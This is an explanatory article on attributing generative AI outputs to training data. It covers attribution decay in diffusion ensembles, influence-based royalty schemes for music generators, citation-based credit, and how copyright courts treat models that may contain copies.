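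In the published study, as MIT describes it, the researchers also kept the removed fraction of the data constant while the training set grew, and the effect of removal still shrank. Each source's shrinking share of the data therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result suggests that in a larger collection, the remaining data can better replace what was removed.

### Whether the ensembles stand in for ordinary generators

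Dai and Gifford trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same data and found that the ensembles' pictures were about as good as the conventional models' by standard measures. The ensembles are therefore usable generators, but they may not depend on their training data in the same way, since two generators can produce equally good pictures and still differ in how much they copy.

The design weakens each source's influence because only half of the ensemble's members train on it. Let A be the average prediction of the 11 members that trained on a source, and B the average of the 11 that didn't. The full ensemble predicts (A + B) / 2, and without the source it predicts B. The difference is (A − B) / 2, half the effect the source would have if every member had trained on it. This halving is the same for large and small training sets, so it can't explain why the radius shrinks, but it makes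 the radius smaller than it might otherwise be.

The ensembles could be especially misleading about memorized pictures. An ordinary generator sometimes reproduces a training image almost exactly, but half the members of an ensemble weren't trained on that image and would tend to pull the result towards something else. Gifford presents this sort of independence as a benefit, and says companies should revise their models so that they can show their outputs aren't derived from individual people or works. That advice implies that their current models don't provide this guarantee.

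Retraining provides better evidence about ordinary generators. The researchers trained 1,282 separate models and found attribution decay without ablation, although only at a small scale. The decay also appeared in text-prompted generators. Whether it occurs in large language models is still an open question, according to MIT.

In most of these experiments, an artist's whole work was also only a small number of images. The largest art collection in the 2024 version had 50,000 images by 2,108 artists, or about 24 each, and another had fewer than two per artist. A famous painter might have thousands of images in a commercial training set, many with her name in the caption. Removing all of them could well make a visible difference to a picture requested in her style, even if removing a lesser-known artist's 24 images did not.

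Deleting an artist's files also doesn't show what a model would produce if the artist had never worked. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) considers a training set without David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* or any of his other work. Dai says that if traces of the painting remained in the data, a generator could still produce something like it. Parodies and photographs could supply those traces, but they exist only because Hockney painted the original, so an unchanged output wouldn't show that he had no influence on it. Dai also finds it ironic that, if training is regarded as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

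### Dividing the money

A payment based on leave-one-out influence would give the owners of the fifty pages nothing. A payment based on similarity would give them equal shares, as would one based on Shapley value. These last two methods give different results in the example with P, Q and R, because a search for the fact would find P and Q but probably miss R, which has the largest Shapley value.

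Researchers have studied this choice most closely in music. In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) developed a way to find training music that sounds like a generated piece. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that royalties should follow causal influence rather than similarity. They would multiply each training piece's influence on a generated piece by the generated piece's revenue. In tests on piano recordings and pop songs, they found that similarity and estimated influence agreed on the most influential pieces but matched poorly overall. They conclude that similarity can catch obvious cases of memorization but is a bad basis for royalties.

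In Deng and colleagues' royalty scheme, if the output is measured by the logarithm of its probability, a training piece's influence on a whole melody equals the sum of its influences on the notes, so a platform could calculate a royalty for any excerpt. The influences of different sources don't necessarily add up in the same way. The scheme's ideal measure is leave-one-out influence, the effect of removing one piece from the training data, so two near-identical recordings could each earn nothing for a melody that depended on having at least one of them.

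The same few tracks also tend to receive high influence estimates whatever the model generates. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned two families of music generators on 30,000 ten-second clips and estimated every clip's influence on each of 480 outputs. They split each score into three parts: the clip's average over all outputs, the difference between that average and its average over a cluster of related outputs, and the remainder, which is specific to the individual output. Suppose a clip scores 4 and 2 on the two outputs in one cluster, and 1 and 1 on the two in another. Its overall average is 2, and its average in the first cluster is 1 higher, so the score of 4 splits into 2 + 1 + 1.

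Han and colleagues found a shared component in every combination of generator and method they tried. Some of it may be an error caused by clips with large gradients. But when they removed the top-scoring tenth of the clips for each component and fine-tuned again, they reported effects on the corresponding outputs, so some of the shared influence seems to be real. A platform that paid by the total score would keep paying certain musicians for songs that had no special connection to their work. It could justify this as payment for improving the generator in general, but it should then say so. Splitting influence into components doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because it groups the outputs but still scores each clip separately.

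In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat a musician's whole catalogue as one source. They fine-tuned an audio generator on 22 catalogues, then retrained it with each catalogue left out in turn and measured the change in loss on 200 generated pieces. They compared these changes with estimates from EK-FAC and D-TRAK. The two methods ranked the musicians about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000, which matters if the scores determine payments.

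The researchers suggest combining a fixed fee with a royalty whose rate depends on how reliable the estimates are:

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

Informativeness is 1 if the estimate tracks the true contribution perfectly and 0 if it is pure noise. Risk aversion measures how much the musician prefers a steady income. In their simplest model, informativeness is s / (1 + s), where s is the ratio of real variation to noise. For the typical musician in the experiment, s and informativeness were both about 0.05. With a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate would be 2.4%. Raising s to 1 would increase the rate to 25%. By the researchers' criterion, the estimates were precise enough to justify paying royalties instead of a fixed fee for at most one of the 22 musicians.

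Zhang and colleagues used one retrained model per catalogue, so chance differences between training runs may have made the estimates look worse than they were. But even perfect estimates would not solve the problem of redundancy. If two musicians have similar styles, removing one catalogue could have little effect on the generator, while removing both could have a large effect. They do say that similar creators add less together than distinct ones. But they also say that losing several distinctive creators does more harm than the sum of the individual losses, because nobody can replace them. This second claim seems backwards. If a generator needs both of two irreplaceable catalogues, losing either one does all the harm, so the individual harms add up to twice the joint harm. The joint harm exceeds the sum when creators can partly replace each other, as with the fifty pages.

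A fixed fee for training use avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what would have happened without a source. But it ignores differences in contribution, and Zhang and colleagues argue that uniform rates are especially bad for musicians with distinctive styles. A settlement can work similarly. Deng and colleagues cite the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a case about pirated books. Such a sum can be divided without tracing particular outputs to particular books.

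### Credit for sources the system records

Developers can also build systems that record what they use. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MixAudio, a music generator from Neutune, the company where most of the researchers work. Users give it recordings instead of text, and it logs which recording it used for each instrumental part. A log doesn't show that a recording affected the result, so the researchers swapped recordings and generated the music again. When they replaced the recording meant to set the timbre, the output's similarity to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and its similarity to the old recording fell from 0.92 to 0.64. The harmony still followed the accompanying music.

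This causal test takes seconds because changing an input doesn't require retraining. It gives clear grounds for paying the owners of the recordings a user supplied. It doesn't measure the influence of the generator's training music, which Neutune licensed separately.

Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* makes a similar case for text. Many AI systems now search the web before answering, and they can link each claim to a page that supports it. The article acknowledges that such a link corroborates the claim but doesn't show that the page caused the system to make it, and that a system may name only one of several sources it relied on. It still argues for these links because readers can use them to check claims, and the people who did the work get visitors.

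That is a good argument for citations, but a weaker one for using them to divide money. If fifty pages state a fact and the system cites one, the choice may depend on little more than their order in the search results. Readers need only one good page to check the fact, but the owners of the other 49 might reasonably object to a scheme that paid only for citations. Some companies and researchers are trying Shapley values instead, according to the article. These are easier to estimate for pages that a system retrieves than for training data, because researchers can run the same model again with different pages in the prompt.

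Creative Commons also points out that finding an influential training example may not identify anyone to credit, because the example is unlikely to include its author's name. If the text is a copy, the person who posted it may not be the author.

### Copying and resemblance in copyright law

Copyright claims depend on different questions from those in a royalty scheme. Copyright protects how a page expresses a fact, but not the fact itself. The owners of the fifty pages would therefore have no claim over a model that stated the fact in its own words, even if they could prove that the model learned the fact from their pages.

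Deng and colleagues explain that US law traditionally requires a copyright claimant to show that the output resembles the protected work closely enough and that its maker had access to that work. Access matters because two people can write the same tune independently. In *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, Chiba-Okabe (2024) examines the disputed "inverse ratio rule", under which stronger evidence of access lowers the similarity a claimant has to show. He proves that the rule, when properly defined, is valid as a principle of probability. The strength of resemblance as evidence of copying therefore depends on what else is known, such as how likely it is that the maker had access to the work.

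Dai and Gifford suggested in 2024 that unattributable pictures might get around copyright standards, because a generator doesn't need access to any particular image to produce them. But a generator may still have used an image it didn't need. A songwriter who has heard a tune on fifty recordings has still had access to it, even if any one recording would have been enough. In MIT's account, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann says that reliable attribution would help courts distinguish copying from coincidence. He adds that the study gives reason to think attribution will fail for interesting models, so courts will need other methods.

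Courts have so far relied on other evidence. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most challenge the use of works in training, where the central question is whether the developer was allowed to copy them, regardless of what the model later produced. A growing number concern outputs that match or resemble a work. One US court rejected the claim that every output of a model infringes the works used to train it.

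Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics it had reproduced, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work can be extracted easily. This test would not require anyone to show which file the model learned the work from. If fifty websites had posted the same lyrics, a developer could prove that the model would have learned them without any one of those sites, but that would not change how easily the lyrics could be extracted.
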